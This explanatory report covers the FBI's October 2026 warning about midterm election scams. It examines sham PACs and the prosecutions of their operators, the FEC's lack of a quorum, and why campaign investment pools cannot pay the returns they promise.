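# Fake PACs, campaign investment pools and phony voter registration sites before the 2026 midterms

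## What the FBI warned of in October 2026

On 15 October 2026, nineteen days before the US midterm elections of 3 November, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) warned that scammers could use the campaign to steal donations and personal data. It issued the warning as a public service announcement (PSA), *Scammers Exploit 2026 U.S. Midterm Election to Perpetrate Multiple Fraud Schemes* (2026), with the alert number I-101526-3-PSA. Midterms fall halfway through a president's four-year term, and voters choose the whole House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate and many state officials, so many campaigns ask the public for money in the same few months.

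The FBI described four schemes. In a campaign investment pool, scammers promise donors a guaranteed return if a candidate wins and encourage them to recruit others for a bigger share of the payout. In the political action committee scheme, scammers collect donations in the name of a committee they have nothing to do with and keep the money. Other scammers take orders for campaign merchandise and never ship it. The voter registration scheme starts with a text message or email telling people they are not registered to vote. The link leads to a fake version of their state's registration page, where the scammers collect whatever visitors type in. All four schemes rely on victims' trust in either a candidate whose name, face or slogan they recognize or the state that runs the election.

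The FBI issued two companion warnings the same day. It listed federal election crimes, such as vote buying and illegal contributions, in one (FBI, 2026) and asked the public to report threats to election workers in the other (FBI, 2026).

### IC3, the FEC and the committees

The FBI issued the warning through its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports of online crime from the public. IC3 opened in May 2000 and has received over 10 million complaints. It now gets almost 3,000 a day, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Victims fill in an online form, and analysts give the complaint a crime type and a loss figure where appropriate. IC3 combines related complaints and refers them to local, state, federal or foreign police for possible investigation. It can also alert a bank to a fraudulent transfer, and the bank can sometimes freeze the money.

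People who file a complaint with IC3 must accept that IC3 will not contact them and that any investigation is up to the agency that receives the complaint. Impostors exploit this, so IC3 also tells the public that it never contacts anyone directly to ask for information or money. A victim who reports an election scam and then gets such a request from someone claiming to be IC3 should assume it is a second scam.

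American campaign finance law has several kinds of political committee, and the frauds exploit confusion about them. A political action committee (PAC) raises and spends money to influence elections. Federal PACs report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which publishes committees' filings and enforces federal campaign finance law in civil cases. Some PACs belong to a corporation, union or trade association and may ask only people associated with that body for money. Others, which the FEC's *Political Action Committees (PACs)* calls nonconnected committees, may ask anyone. An unexpected request from a PAC that the recipient has no tie to would therefore normally come from a nonconnected committee, if the PAC is genuine. An individual may give an ordinary PAC up to $5,000 a year, according to USAFacts' *Political action committee definition*.

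A super PAC may raise unlimited sums but may not give money to candidates. USAFacts' *Super PAC definition* traces super PACs to 2010, when a federal appeals court ruled in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* that contribution limits were unconstitutional for groups that make only independent expenditures. The Campaign Legal Center's *PACs, Super PACs and More* notes that a super PAC must still register, like any other political committee.

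A candidate committee is one that a candidate authorises to receive campaign contributions. The FEC distinguishes these committees from PACs, but the FBI, in describing the scheme, loosely gave a "candidate's campaign committee" as an example of a PAC. The difference matters to donors checking a request, because a PAC that uses a candidate's name in its appeals may be lawful without being the candidate's own committee. Someone who means to give to the candidate needs to find that committee in the FEC's records.

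The FBI's label for the scheme, "ScamPACs", covers two different frauds. In PAC impersonation, someone with no link to a real committee collects money in its name. A registered scam PAC has filed with the FEC but deceives its donors and spends their money mainly on its operators and more fundraising. The FBI describes only impersonation in its list of schemes and mentions registered scam PACs later, in its tips. In this report, "sham PAC" means either kind.

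Personally identifiable information (PII) means details such as a name, birth date, address or Social Security number that a thief can use to pose as the victim. Phishing is the use of deceptive emails to make people give up data, money or access, and smishing is phishing by text message. IC3's statistics use a broader definition of phishing that includes texts and phone calls. The FBI used neither word in the October warning, though the false notice about voter registration fits both. The next day, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal body that helps protect election systems from hackers, issued a separate alert that was mainly about phishing. The agencies told officials, campaigns and voters to expect messages designed to steal passwords and personal information, as EconoTimes' *FBI, CISA Warn of AI Cyber Threats Ahead of US Midterms* (2026)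 reported.

### What changed since 2024

The October warning updates the FBI's *Scammers Exploit 2024 US General Election to Perpetrate Multiple Fraud Schemes* (2024), which came out on 29 October 2024, a week before that year's presidential election. Most of the new text resembles the earlier one.

| | 29 October 2024 | 15 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time before the vote | 7 days | 19 days |
| Opening statement | Scammers are exploiting the election | Scammers "could exploit" the election |
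| Schemes | Investment pool, PAC, merchandise, voter registration | The same four, in the same order |
| Artificial intelligence | Nothing | A passage on generated voices, images and messages |
| Checking a committee | Look up its registration with the FEC; some scam PACs have one | Look up its registration and its finances; high overheads may point to a scam |
| Unsolicited contact | Be cautious, give no personal data, do not click unknown links | The same, and confirm that the contact details belong to the organisation |
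| Where to report | IC3, as quickly as possible | A local FBI field office or IC3 |
| Help for older victims | A telephone hotline for people aged 60 or over | None |

The FBI tightened the wording of the scheme descriptions without changing their substance, but it dropped one useful remark from the paragraph on voter registration. In 2024 it had pointed out that recipients of the message may already be registered, so the alarming news in it may be false.

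The most visible addition is the passage on AI. The FBI said scammers use AI tools to imitate candidates, campaigns, government bodies and people the victim trusts, and that this realism makes the fraud harder to spot and victims more likely to lose money. It gave no figures or examples for either claim, but referred readers to a December 2024 PSA on criminals' use of generative AI. That PSA appeared five weeks after the 2024 election warning, which may be why the earlier warning didn't cover the subject.

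For donors, the new advice about a committee's spending is probably the more important change. In 2024 the FBI acknowledged that some scam PACs register with the FEC and said that "additional due diligence may be necessary", but didn't explain what that would involve. It now tells donors to look for high reported spending on fundraising, consulting, compliance or other administration. Donors can only check this for committees that file reports, so the advice is aimed at registered scam PACs. The FBI left these out of its scheme descriptions, and someone who read only those descriptions would think that impostors were the only danger.

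The other new tip is to confirm that the contact details in an unsolicited message belong to the organisation it claims to come from.

It is harder to explain why the 2026 warning omits the number of the Justice Department's Elder Justice Hotline. The 2024 warning ended with that number, for victims aged 60 or over who needed help filing a complaint. People in that age group filed 201,266 complaints with IC3 in 2025 and reported losses of $7.7 billion, over a third of all the money lost. Both figures were the highest of any age group. The FBI gave no reason for leaving the number out, and the omission does not mean that the hotline has closed.

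### No count of election fraud

The FBI titled its October warning as though scammers were already exploiting the 2026 election, but wrote in the first sentence that they "could exploit" it. It added that these schemes have previously exploited state and local elections, but did not name one. It also did not give the number of victims or the amount lost, or identify any suspect or case. The warning shows that the FBI considers the schemes real enough to warn about twice in two years, but not whether they cost Americans thousands of dollars or many millions in 2026.

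IC3 received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.877 billion, an average of $20,699 per complaint. Complaints rose from 859,532 in 2024, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, and losses rose by 26 per cent. Many fraud victims never file a complaint, some file more than one, and the loss figures can change as investigators learn more.

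IC3's complaint figures can't be broken down by election. IC3 assigns each complaint only one of 26 crime types, including "other", none of which concerns elections or political donations. Going by the FBI's definitions, a campaign investment pool would probably be counted among the 72,984 complaints of investment fraud, and a counterfeit registration page among the 191,561 of phishing and spoofing or the 31,675 of identity theft. A sham PAC doesn't clearly fit any type. The charity category, with 662 complaints and $7.9 million in losses, covers false appeals for charities and disaster victims, and a PAC is neither. Analysts can add a descriptor to a complaint for cryptocurrency, AI or crimes against children, but there is none for elections.

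The same annual report gives separate figures for frauds much narrower than IC3's official categories, so the FBI can identify complaints about a particular fraud in its files. The report lists about 725 complaints and $311.8 million in losses from gold courier scams, in which someone comes to collect cash or precious metals from the victim, and about 1,600 complaints and $160 million in losses from fake investment clubs. The FBI either has not done the same for election scams or has not published the result.

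Even a good breakdown of the 2025 data would be of limited use here, because 2025 had no nationwide federal election. The report on 2025 came out in April 2026, so on the same timetable the midterm-year figures will not appear before spring 2027.

Increases in related categories are also weak evidence of what voters would face a year later. Complaints about people posing as government officials almost doubled in 2025, from about 17,300 to over 32,000. But FEDagent's *Cyber Scams Impersonating U.S. Officials Nearly Double in 2025* reports that the callers' usual stories were about government benefits, tax filings and Social Security numbers, not voter registration.

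As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public figure, from the FBI or anyone else, for complaints or losses from the four schemes in this election. On 27 October, a week before election day, Detroit radio station WJR's *Scammers Using Election Buzz to Target Voters, FBI Says* (2026) passed on the FBI's advice but gave no count of victims in Michigan or anywhere else. Three weeks after the vote, the Justice Department (2026) announced that its prosecutors had acted since March in over 400 scam cases against over 800 defendants, a total that includes scams of every sort. In the statements published with it, Attorney General Todd Blanche and FBI Director Kash Patel talked about transnational criminal organisations and scam centres but did not mention the election. By 30 November, the FBI's Jacksonville office had moved on to holiday shopping, Newsroom America reported.

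Some press coverage suggests that the schemes were already under way. The day after the warning, Markovic (2026) wrote in *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data*, published on the security news site Help Net Security, that fraudsters "are borrowing" candidates' names and logos, where the FBI had written "could". The article's information on these scams comes only from the FBI's text and an analyst at Cofense, an email security company. It cites no victim or recording of a cloned voice. Coverage of this kind should not count as separate evidence that the schemes were under way.

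### Merchandise that never ships

The merchandise scheme is the simplest of the four and the least political. A buyer pays for a candidate's hat or shirt from a seller with no link to the campaign, and nothing arrives. The seller uses a campaign logo and benefits from buyers' hurry before the election, but this is otherwise ordinary shopping fraud. The FBI called it a "classic" non-delivery fraud in 2024 and kept the description in 2026. IC3's category for non-payment and non-delivery had 56,478 complaints and $503.4 million in losses in 2025, but it also covers sellers who shipped goods and never got paid, and buyers who received something worse than they ordered. The average loss was about $8,900, far above the price of a campaign shirt, so political merchandise can hardly account for much of the money. The figure is general enough that the FBI's Jacksonville office used it in a warning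 to Christmas shoppers. The FBI's advice is also what it would tell any online shopper, which is to check the company's customer reviews and any complaints filed with the Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that keeps records on businesses, before buying.

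## Sham political action committees and where the donations go

The term "scam PAC" covers two frauds that differ in how they handle donations. An impostor keeps the whole donation, while a registered scam PAC accepts it openly and has to report it to the FEC. Registered scam PACs therefore leave much better evidence, including filings, invoices and bank records, which federal prosecutors have described in several cases.

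### When an impostor takes the money

PAC impersonation begins with an unsolicited call, text or email in the name of a real super PAC or candidate committee. The donor pays through the link or number provided, but the money goes to an account the scammer controls, and none of it reaches the cause. The scammer has no treasurer and files no reports.

Victims have little reason to notice the fraud because, unlike someone who orders a campaign hat from a fake shop, they aren't expecting a delivery. That may keep the number of complaints low.

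Investigators also have less evidence. The impostor's name does not appear in the FEC's records, and the real committee's filings can at best show that it never received the donation. The remaining leads are the payment and the phone number, email address or website the scammer used. Quick reporting matters because a bank can freeze only money that is still in the account.

*FEC Continues to Grapple with Scam PACs*, by the law firm Wiley, describes committees that are fraudulent from the start and never register, and treats them as more serious than registered committees that spend everything on overheads. The donor loses the whole gift, as with impersonation, but has a better chance of spotting the fraud beforehand. A search of the FEC's records should find nothing for an invented committee, whereas a search for an impersonated one finds a genuine registration, which may wrongly reassure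 the victim.

### One PAC for each nominee

In 2016 Matthew Tunstall, Robert Reyes and Kyle Davies ran two PACs at once, one for supporters of each major party's presidential nominee. The indictment named the committees, Liberty Action Group and Progressive Priorities, but not the nominees. Axios' *3 men charged over alleged scam PACs* (2021) identified the nominees as Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton.

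These PACs typically first reached donors through robocalls, automated calls that play a recording. The calls included audio clips of the candidates and asked for "emergency" donations, according to The Daily Beast, which quoted the indictment. Small donors would get a sticker, and anyone who gave $1,000 or more would get a signed photo of the candidate. Each PAC also had a website that made it look legitimate.

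The donation then went into the PAC's funds. The indictment put the total raised at about $3.5 million, of which roughly two-thirds went to the three men: about $1.5 million to Tunstall's personal and business accounts, $714,000 to Reyes's and $84,000 to Davies's. They also spent donations on more robocalls and, according to passages of the indictment that uPolitics quoted, on their own unrelated businesses.

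Of $3.5 million in donations, about $19 in total reached a candidate's committee or any political cause. That is about a twentieth of a cent for every $100 donated.

Tunstall and Reyes also used an outside vendor to hide some of the money. They told it to withdraw about $353,000 more from the two PACs than it was owed and to pay the surplus to shell companies they controlled, according to the Justice Department's *Three Individuals Sentenced for Soliciting Millions of Dollars in Contributions*. Such a payment can pass for an ordinary business expense in a committee's accounts. The men also forged names on FEC filings and used other people's names, sometimes without those people's knowledge, so a donor who found the registration would not have learned who was behind the PAC.

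Prosecutors charged the three with conspiracy and wire fraud, the use of phone calls, emails or other electronic communications to get money by deception. The Justice Department's *Three Individuals Charged with $3.5 Million Scheme to Collect Contributions* adds that Tunstall and Reyes faced money laundering charges. All three pleaded guilty to conspiracy, and Tunstall and Reyes each admitted one count of money laundering. By sentencing in 2023, the department put the money raised at about $4 million. Tunstall received ten years in prison, Reyes seven years in prison, and Davies five years of probation.

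BuzzFeed News reported in 2016 on the links between the two committees, but the charges did not come until November 2021. By then, CNN had reported that Tunstall set up two more pro-Trump PACs in 2018 and 2019. Together they raised $3.4 million and paid Tunstall at least $738,000, according to The Daily Beast's summary. Axios noted that the criminal case did not include those later allegations.

### PACs that sounded like charities

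Richard Zeitlin owned telemarketing call centres in Las Vegas that raised money for other people's PACs. His case shows that the fraud can start with a fundraiser rather than the person who registered the committee. According to the Justice Department, from about 2017 to 2020 he told his employees to change the scripts for certain PACs so that donors would think they were giving to a charity. A donor who thought the gift would help sick children or injured police officers was, at best, funding political advocacy.

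The PACs' names made them easier to mistake for charities. In *United States v. Richard Zeitlin*, the Justice Department listed 20 committees that had used Zeitlin's call centres. Seven had names that referred to police officers, firefighters or other emergency workers, six to veterans, and four to an illness or autism. The other three had general names such as "For A Better America". Being listed does not mean that a committee was a fraud or that its officers knew what the callers were saying. When one treasurer passed on complaints from donors who had been told the PAC was a charity, Zeitlin denied that such calls were being made and refused to hand over recordings.

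Zeitlin's call centre businesses typically kept about 90 per cent of what donors gave, leaving the PAC about $10 from a $100 donation. The PAC also had to pay its running costs out of that $10, so even less was left for political work. In some instances, Zeitlin's businesses kept the entire donation.

Zeitlin lied under oath about the scripts in a civil case in December 2020, and in May 2022, after learning of the federal investigation, he told employees to delete messages. The FBI arrested him in August 2023. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in September 2024, and that December Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 121 months in prison. Kaplan also ordered him to forfeit $8,906,760, his proceeds from the crime, and to pay the same amount in restitution to victims.

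That sum is small compared with what his companies earned from PACs. The Lever, an investigative news site, cited a Reuters finding that four of his firms took in more than $27.6 million from the start of 2017 to mid-2019. The forfeiture covers only money that prosecutors tied to the crime. Much of the rest may have been legal income, even if little of it went toward what donors hoped to support.

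Earlier action by regulators had achieved little. California sued one of his companies in 2009 over allegedly misleading calls, and the company settled for $17,000 without admitting wrongdoing. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, investigated two of his companies in 2018 but dropped the case.

PACs kept paying companies linked to Zeitlin after his arrest. The Lever reported in 2024 that the companies had received about $13 million from PACs since January 2023, down from $20.5 million at the same point in the previous election cycle. Zeitlin spent most of that time in jail awaiting trial. A former federal prosecutor told The Lever that the companies could keep operating because the case was still pending. The Justice Department needs a conviction before it can take assets through criminal forfeiture.

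The Lever examined six pro-police PACs that used these companies and had raised substantial sums. They spent about 70 to 95 per cent of their money on fundraising and less than 5 per cent on campaigns or advertisements for candidates. One donor, a restaurant server in Illinois, gave about $500 to such a PAC after a phone call and learned of the problem only when a reporter contacted him.

The suspected scam committees in The Lever's investigation raised $14.3 million in the 18 months to June 2024, while legitimate law enforcement PACs raised about $650,000. That comparison depends on how The Lever classified the committees, and no court has ruled on most of them.

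### Other ways to divert donations

Kelley Rogers, a political consultant in Maryland, ran several conservative PACs, including Conservative StrikeForce. In 2013 that PAC told donors by email that their money would help two candidates in Virginia by getting voters to the polls and hiring lawyers to protect the integrity of the election. Rogers had no intention of keeping these promises. The donations paid for neither effort, according to the Justice Department's *Political Consultant Sentenced for Fraud Involving Scam PACs*. Rogers and others also billed his PACs for work that nobody had done.

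Scott Mackenzie, the treasurer of about 52 PACs, including Conservative StrikeForce, was sentenced for filing false reports. He reported about $32,500 in payments to a friend as fees for services to the PACs. The friend sold umbrellas and had done no such work, and the money went into a bank account the friend shared with Mackenzie. The Justice Department's *Treasurer of Multiple Political Action Committees Sentenced for Filing False Reports* also describes how he hid at least $172,200 in legal fees. Two other PACs had used their donors' money to defend Conservative StrikeForce and related companies against a lawsuit by a former candidate for governor of Virginia.

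Kyle Prall of Texas set up committees with names such as Feel Bern, HC4President and Trump Victory during the 2016 campaign. He advertised online that donations would pay for things such as transporting voters to the polls. According to the Justice Department's *Texas Man Sentenced to Prison for Fraudulent Scheme*, Prall raised $548,428, moved $205,496 to himself through sham companies and gave less than $5,100, under 1 per cent of the total, to political causes. Most of the rest went on raising more money. The share that reached political causes was still far higher than in Tunstall's case. Prall also used the committees' debit cards for a trip to Belize, bottle service and a pet-cleaning fee.

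| Defendant | Role | Money involved | Convicted of | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prall | Ran several PACs | $548,428 raised | Mail fraud | 3 years |
| Rogers | Ran several PACs | $491,299 in restitution | Wire fraud | 3 years |
| Mackenzie | Treasurer of about 52 PACs | About $32,500 paid out under false descriptions, plus hidden legal fees | False reports to the FEC | 1 year and 1 day |
| Tunstall | Ran two PACs with Reyes and Davies | About $4 million raised by all three | Conspiracy, money laundering | 10 years |
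| Reyes | As above | As above | Conspiracy, money laundering | 7 years |
| Davies | As above | As above | Conspiracy | 5 years' probation |
| Zeitlin | Raised money for other people's PACs | $8,906,760 in proceeds | Conspiracy to commit wire fraud | 10 years and 1 month |

The court ordered Prall to pay restitution equal to the full amount he raised, but donors may wait a long time for money that the defendant has already spent.

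Tunstall and Prall took money from supporters of both parties, but registered scam PACs seem to be more common on the right. Zhao Li, a researcher at New York University, found that over 80 per cent of alleged scam PACs named in news reports presented themselves as conservative, according to The Lever. One possible reason is that robocallers target older people, who give more often and tend to be more conservative. The figure also depends on which committees journalists chose to investigate. ScamBusters (2026), an advocacy group that wants to help Democrats win elections, says that millions of dollars from Democratic supporters end up with consultants and operatives each year. Because the group is partisan, its claim is better read as a sign of concern on the left than as a measurement.

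### High overheads are legal and lying is not

A PAC can legally spend most of its income on fundraising. Its operators can also pay themselves salaries or hire companies they have ties to, as The Lever explains. They break the law when they lie to donors about how they will use the money or lie to the FEC about how they spent it.

All the convictions above depend on a lie of this sort. Prosecutors did not have to show that Zeitlin's 90 per cent was too much, because he had told donors that a PAC was a charity. If his callers had described the PACs accurately, the same division of the money might have been legal. Rogers and Prall promised specific services and did not provide them. In Mackenzie's case the lie was in the FEC reports, so prosecutors did not need to prove what donors had heard.

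The choice between wire fraud and mail fraud depends mainly on whether the scheme used electronic communications or the post. Neither offence is specific to politics, so prosecutors can bring charges whether the false appeal came from a registered PAC, an invented one or an impostor using a real committee's name. But they need evidence of deliberate deception, which is much harder to get than a spending report. The Justice Department has used these laws only in extreme cases, according to Wiley.

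A PAC can have high overheads for honest reasons. A new PAC has no list of past supporters and must pay to reach strangers, most of whom will give nothing. If it succeeds, later appeals to the same donors cost less. An outsider group without wealthy backers has to collect many small gifts, and each takes about as much work as a large one. Some costs also barely change with a PAC's size. A PAC that spends $20,000 a year on bookkeeping and legal advice would use 40 per cent of its income if it raised $50,000, but 1 per cent if it raised $2 million.

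A committee that saves its money for advertisements in October will also report mostly overheads in the spring. A fixed legal limit could therefore punish small and new groups while leaving large ones alone. The Constitution also protects donations and political appeals as free speech. Reform advocates told The Lever that any new law would have to reach dishonest operators without restricting that right.

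High overheads are more suspicious when they last for years, and more so when the same few companies collect the fees. The Zeitlin-linked PACs that The Lever examined partly fit both descriptions, since they shared vendors and several had treasurers with long ties to Zeitlin. The FBI told donors that a committee with high administrative costs "may be a scam".

### The ban on posing as a candidate

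One federal law, section 30124 of title 52 of the US Code, deals directly with political impersonation. It contains two prohibitions, as the FEC's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024) explains. The first bars candidates and their agents from pretending to speak for another candidate or party in a way that damages them. The second, which matters more here, bars anyone from raising money by falsely claiming to act for a candidate or party.

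The ban does not extend to people who pose as a PAC or raise money for a political organisation that doesn't exist. In the fraud that the FBI described in October, the scammer may pose as either a super PAC or a candidate's committee. A scammer who falsely claims to collect for the candidate's committee violates section 30124, but one who names a super PAC may not, even if the donor loses the same amount. Prosecutors could charge both with wire fraud, but the FEC, which can bring only civil cases, would have much less legal basis for a case against the second.

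Registered scam PACs can also fall outside the ban, because many claim only to support a candidate, which a PAC may do without the candidate's permission. None of the convictions in the table was for breaking this law.

The FEC has asked Congress to address the problem every year since at least 2016, according to Wiley. In December 2023 it asked for action on payments to vendors that have financial ties to a PAC's operators. On 12 December 2024 it approved 17 recommendations, including a prohibition on fraudulent PAC practices and a wider ban on misrepresentation. The FEC ranked these as priorities, but below its "highest priority" requests, which included higher pay for its commissioners and senior staff.

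Congress has not made the requested change. It last amended section 30124 in 2002, according to Counsel Stack's *Fraudulent misrepresentation of campaign authority*. In 2023 Katie Porter, then a Democratic member of the House, introduced a bill to stop PACs from paying companies run by their operators or the operators' relatives. The bill would probably not have affected the PACs that hired Zeitlin, because their operators do not appear to be related to him. Michael Beckel of Issue One, a group that campaigns against big money in politics, told The Lever that other issues in Washington kept pushing this one aside.

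In September 2024 the FEC decided not to write new rules on AI in campaign advertisements, but it confirmed that the existing ban applies whatever technology someone uses. A scammer who asks for donations in a candidate's cloned voice breaks the same law as one who forges the candidate's letterhead.

### The FEC without a quorum

During the 2026 campaign, the FEC lacked the quorum it needed to enforce even existing law. It has six seats, and most important decisions need four votes. *Federal Election Commission*, a briefing for Congress (Garrett, 2025), reports that three commissioners left between January and April 2025. Sean Cooksey resigned to work for Vice President Vance, and President Trump removed Ellen Weintraub, who disputes that he had the power to do so. Allen Dickerson's resignation at the end of April left three members, one too few for a quorum. Trey Trainor resigned in October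 2025, leaving only Shana Broussard and Dara Lindenbaum, both Democrats.

FEC staff still review committees' reports, accept complaints and recommend which ones to pursue, according to Broussard (2026), in *Statement of Chair Shana M. Broussard on the One-Year Anniversary*. Committees must still file reports, so donors can look up what a PAC reported spending. But the commissioners cannot resolve enforcement cases, issue rules or take most cases to court. Someone who complained to the FEC about a PAC in October 2026 could expect staff to read the complaint, but no further action until the Senate confirmed more commissioners.

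CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce* (2026) described the Federal Election Commission's inability to enforce campaign finance law on 7 October, eight days before the FBI's warning. CBS counted 307 enforcement cases in the backlog, up from 154 a year earlier, according to Greenwood (2026), in *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees*. The total covers all kinds of campaign finance complaints, including some against the president and the richest man in the world, according to Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026), which quotes the New York Times. It therefore doesn't show how many sham PACs there are.

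Outages also hit the FEC's electronic filing system just before the election. Ten former Republican officials of the commission mentioned a suspected hack in a letter urging the Senate to act. They noted that the agency has to maintain the systems that give the public campaign finance information, as well as enforce the law.

The Senate Rules Committee voted on 1 December to send two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, to the full Senate, according to Greenwood (2026), in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*. Trump had nominated them in February. Confirmation looked likely, since Republicans hold 53 seats until Democrats take the majority in January. As of 2 December, the FEC still had only two commissioners and had gone 19 months without a quorum, more than twice as long as any previous gap.

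Two more members would restore the quorum, but with four commissioners and four votes needed, both Democrats and both Republicans would have to agree on every case. They would also start with a backlog of more than 300 cases, nearly a third of them close to the five-year time limit, and with fewer experienced staff. The New York Times expects dozens of cases to end in dismissal.

The missing quorum probably matters less for sham PACs than these numbers suggest. A fully staffed FEC would still have no power to punish a PAC for high overheads, and little power over someone posing as a PAC. The quorum matters most for cases of false reporting and fundraising in a candidate's name, which the FEC can pursue under existing law.

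### Criminal cases in 2025 and 2026

The Justice Department can prosecute without the FEC's permission, and, as Garrett notes, the lack of a quorum at the FEC does not affect criminal enforcement. The FBI investigated all the cases in the table. So in 2026 the department was the only federal body able to take a sham PAC's operators to court and see the case through.

There is no public sign that any of the more than 400 scam cases in the Justice Department's November total involves a sham PAC, though in principle any of them could. The total combines new charges, extraditions, guilty verdicts and sentences. US agents and prosecutors also helped police in more than ten countries raid call centres and compounds, and Patel put the illicit funds seized in an FBI operation against scam centres at nearly $17 billion.

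No other federal prosecution of a sham PAC seems to have made the news in 2025 or 2026. Zeitlin's sentencing in December 2024 may be the most recent in a major case.

That is weak evidence that such frauds have become rarer, because these cases take years to bring. Tunstall and the others stopped collecting in about April 2017 and were indicted four and a half years later. Zeitlin was arrested more than two and a half years after the fraud ended. At that pace, charges over sham PACs in the 2026 midterms would not come before 2029.

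## Campaign investment pools that promise a return

Unlike donors to a sham PAC, members of a campaign investment pool expect their money back with a profit once the candidate has won, and more if they recruit others. The FBI said in 2024 that the pool was supposed to fund the campaign and grow until the candidate won.

The offer contradicts itself, because a return that depends on a candidate winning is not guaranteed. In its October warning, the FBI did not say how large the promised returns are, how much victims typically pay, how scammers find them, or whether the organisers pose as campaign staff or private supporters. Its only advice specific to this scheme is that campaign donations are not investments, and donors will not earn a return or get their money back.

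### Why a campaign can't pay a return

A campaign spends most of its money before election day, on expenses such as advertising, staff and travel. Winning puts the candidate in office but brings the campaign no income to share out. A campaign also has no equivalent of the factory or product that a company may have after spending its investors' money.

Some campaigns do have money left over, but federal law limits how they can use it. Section 30114 of the U.S. Code's *Title 52—Voting and Elections* lets candidates for federal office use contributions for the campaign, the costs of holding office, charity, party committees, state and local candidates and other lawful purposes. It forbids "any person" to convert a contribution to personal use, so the ban also covers people who aren't candidates. The FBI listed personal use of campaign funds as a federal election crime in one of its companion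 warnings.

Campaign money goes to personal use if it pays for an expense that would exist even if the candidate were not running, according to the FEC's *Personal use*. The statute's examples include a mortgage, a vacation and a country club membership. Payouts to donors are not on the list, and a pool's organiser might argue that the debt to donors exists only because of the campaign. The FEC's rule on investments leaves little room for that argument, because a campaign may pay investment expenses only if the whole investment and its proceeds go towards the election or another permitted use, such as a gift to charity. A supporter's private profit would not qualify.

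Campaigns can lawfully invest their money, and the FEC concluded in 2014 that a committee may buy bitcoin as an investment. These arrangements look a little like a pool, so a scammer's story may sound more plausible to someone who has heard of them. But the earnings belong to the campaign, which must move them back into its main account before spending them, as the FEC's *Investment income* explains.

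Supporters can also lend money to a campaign and be repaid. The FEC counts the loan as a contribution until the campaign repays it, and a loan above the contribution limit is illegal even if the campaign repays it in full. The campaign must keep reporting the loan until it is repaid, so someone who has supposedly lent money to a federal candidate can look for the loan in the candidate committee's reports.

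Section 30114 shows why the promise must be false, but the scammer probably doesn't violate it, because it applies to contributions that a candidate has accepted and the pool's money never reaches a candidate. Prosecutors would more likely charge wire fraud, as they did with several operators of sham PACs. Federal campaign finance rules don't cover candidates for governor or mayor, whose campaigns come under state law, but those campaigns have no profits to share either.

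### Between a Ponzi scheme and a pyramid scheme

A Ponzi scheme is an investment fraud in which the operator pays earlier investors with money from later ones and passes the payments off as profit. Investors only have to wait for their returns, which they think come from a business or a skilled trader. In a pyramid scheme, members pay to join and know that they earn money mainly by recruiting others, who then have to recruit too.

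A campaign investment pool rewards recruitment, as a pyramid scheme does, but members who recruit nobody still expect a profit, as investors in a Ponzi scheme do.

A campaign investment pool differs from a classic Ponzi scheme in when investors expect to be paid. A Ponzi operator has to keep paying returns. Investors who get their returns on time stay in, often add more and tell their friends, and the scheme collapses when new money no longer covers the payments. The organiser of a campaign pool promises no payout until the candidate has won, and so can keep all the money from the start.

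This probably makes the fraud harder to sell and slower to detect. Members have no early payout to show their friends, so they have to recruit through personal trust and enthusiasm for the candidate. They also have no missed payment to alarm them, so someone who joined a pool in September 2026 might suspect nothing until after 3 November, when a bank would have little chance of freezing the money.

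A candidate's defeat would also give the organiser an excuse not to pay. Members who had accepted that the payout depended on a win might conclude that they had backed the wrong candidate, and never report a crime. This is an inference from the terms of the offer, and the FBI did not make it. If it is right, complaints would come mostly from supporters of winning candidates and would understate the number of victims.

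### A pool of twenty people

If 20 people each pay $500 into a pool that promises a 50 per cent gain, the organiser collects $10,000 and owes each member $750, or $15,000 in total. An organiser who kept all the money safe would still be $5,000 short. If the organiser passed the money to the campaign, as members expect, the campaign would spend it and the pool would have nothing to pay out.

Suppose each of the 20 members recruits three more people on the same terms, and every new recruit does the same.

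| Round of recruiting | Members | Collected | Owed | Shortfall | Extra payments of $500 needed to cover it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | $10,000 | $15,000 | $5,000 | 10 |
| First | 80 | $40,000 | $60,000 | $20,000 | 40 |
| Second | 260 | $130,000 | $195,000 | $65,000 | 130 |
| Third | 800 | $400,000 | $600,000 | $200,000 | 400 |
| Fourth | 2,420 | $1,210,000 | $1,815,000 | $605,000 | 1,210 |
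| Fifth | 7,280 | $3,640,000 | $5,460,000 | $1,820,000 | 3,640 |

Each recruit pays $500 and is owed $750, so every recruit adds $250 to the shortfall and no number of them can close it. The last column gives the number of additional people who would have to pay $500 and get nothing back to cover the shortfall. By the fifteenth round, the pool would need about 430 million members, more than the population of the United States.

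A Ponzi operator can put this problem off for years because investors' claims fall due at different times and new deposits can cover the interest owed. In a campaign pool, however, all the claims fall due after the same election.

The table leaves out the reward for recruiting. Suppose the organiser promised $50 for each new member (the FBI gave no figure, so this one is invented). The first 20 members would each expect $900 after recruiting three people, and the pool would owe $63,000 instead of $60,000. The FBI's phrase, a larger "share of the payout", could also mean a larger percentage of a fixed sum. Recruiters would then gain at the expense of other members, so the organiser could hardly guarantee those members' returns.

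None of this matters to a scammer who never intends to pay, but people who receive such an offer can test it by asking who will provide the extra $250. A request for $500 isn't a warning sign in itself, because many genuine donors give that much.

### How a legal bet differs

Someone who thinks a candidate will win can legally try to profit from that prediction. In October 2024 a federal appeals court allowed Kalshi, a federally regulated exchange, to offer contracts on election results. A typical contract pays $1 if a named candidate wins and nothing otherwise. Its price depends on how likely traders think a win is.

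At about 67 cents each, $500 would buy roughly 750 contracts, which would pay $750 if the candidate won. Before fees, that is the same gain as in the example. Another trader has put up the remaining 33 cents or so on each contract by betting against the candidate. If 20 people each put in $500, traders on the other side would have to put up about $5,000, the amount missing from the pool. Everyone in a campaign investment pool backs the same candidate, so there are no losing bets to pay the winners.

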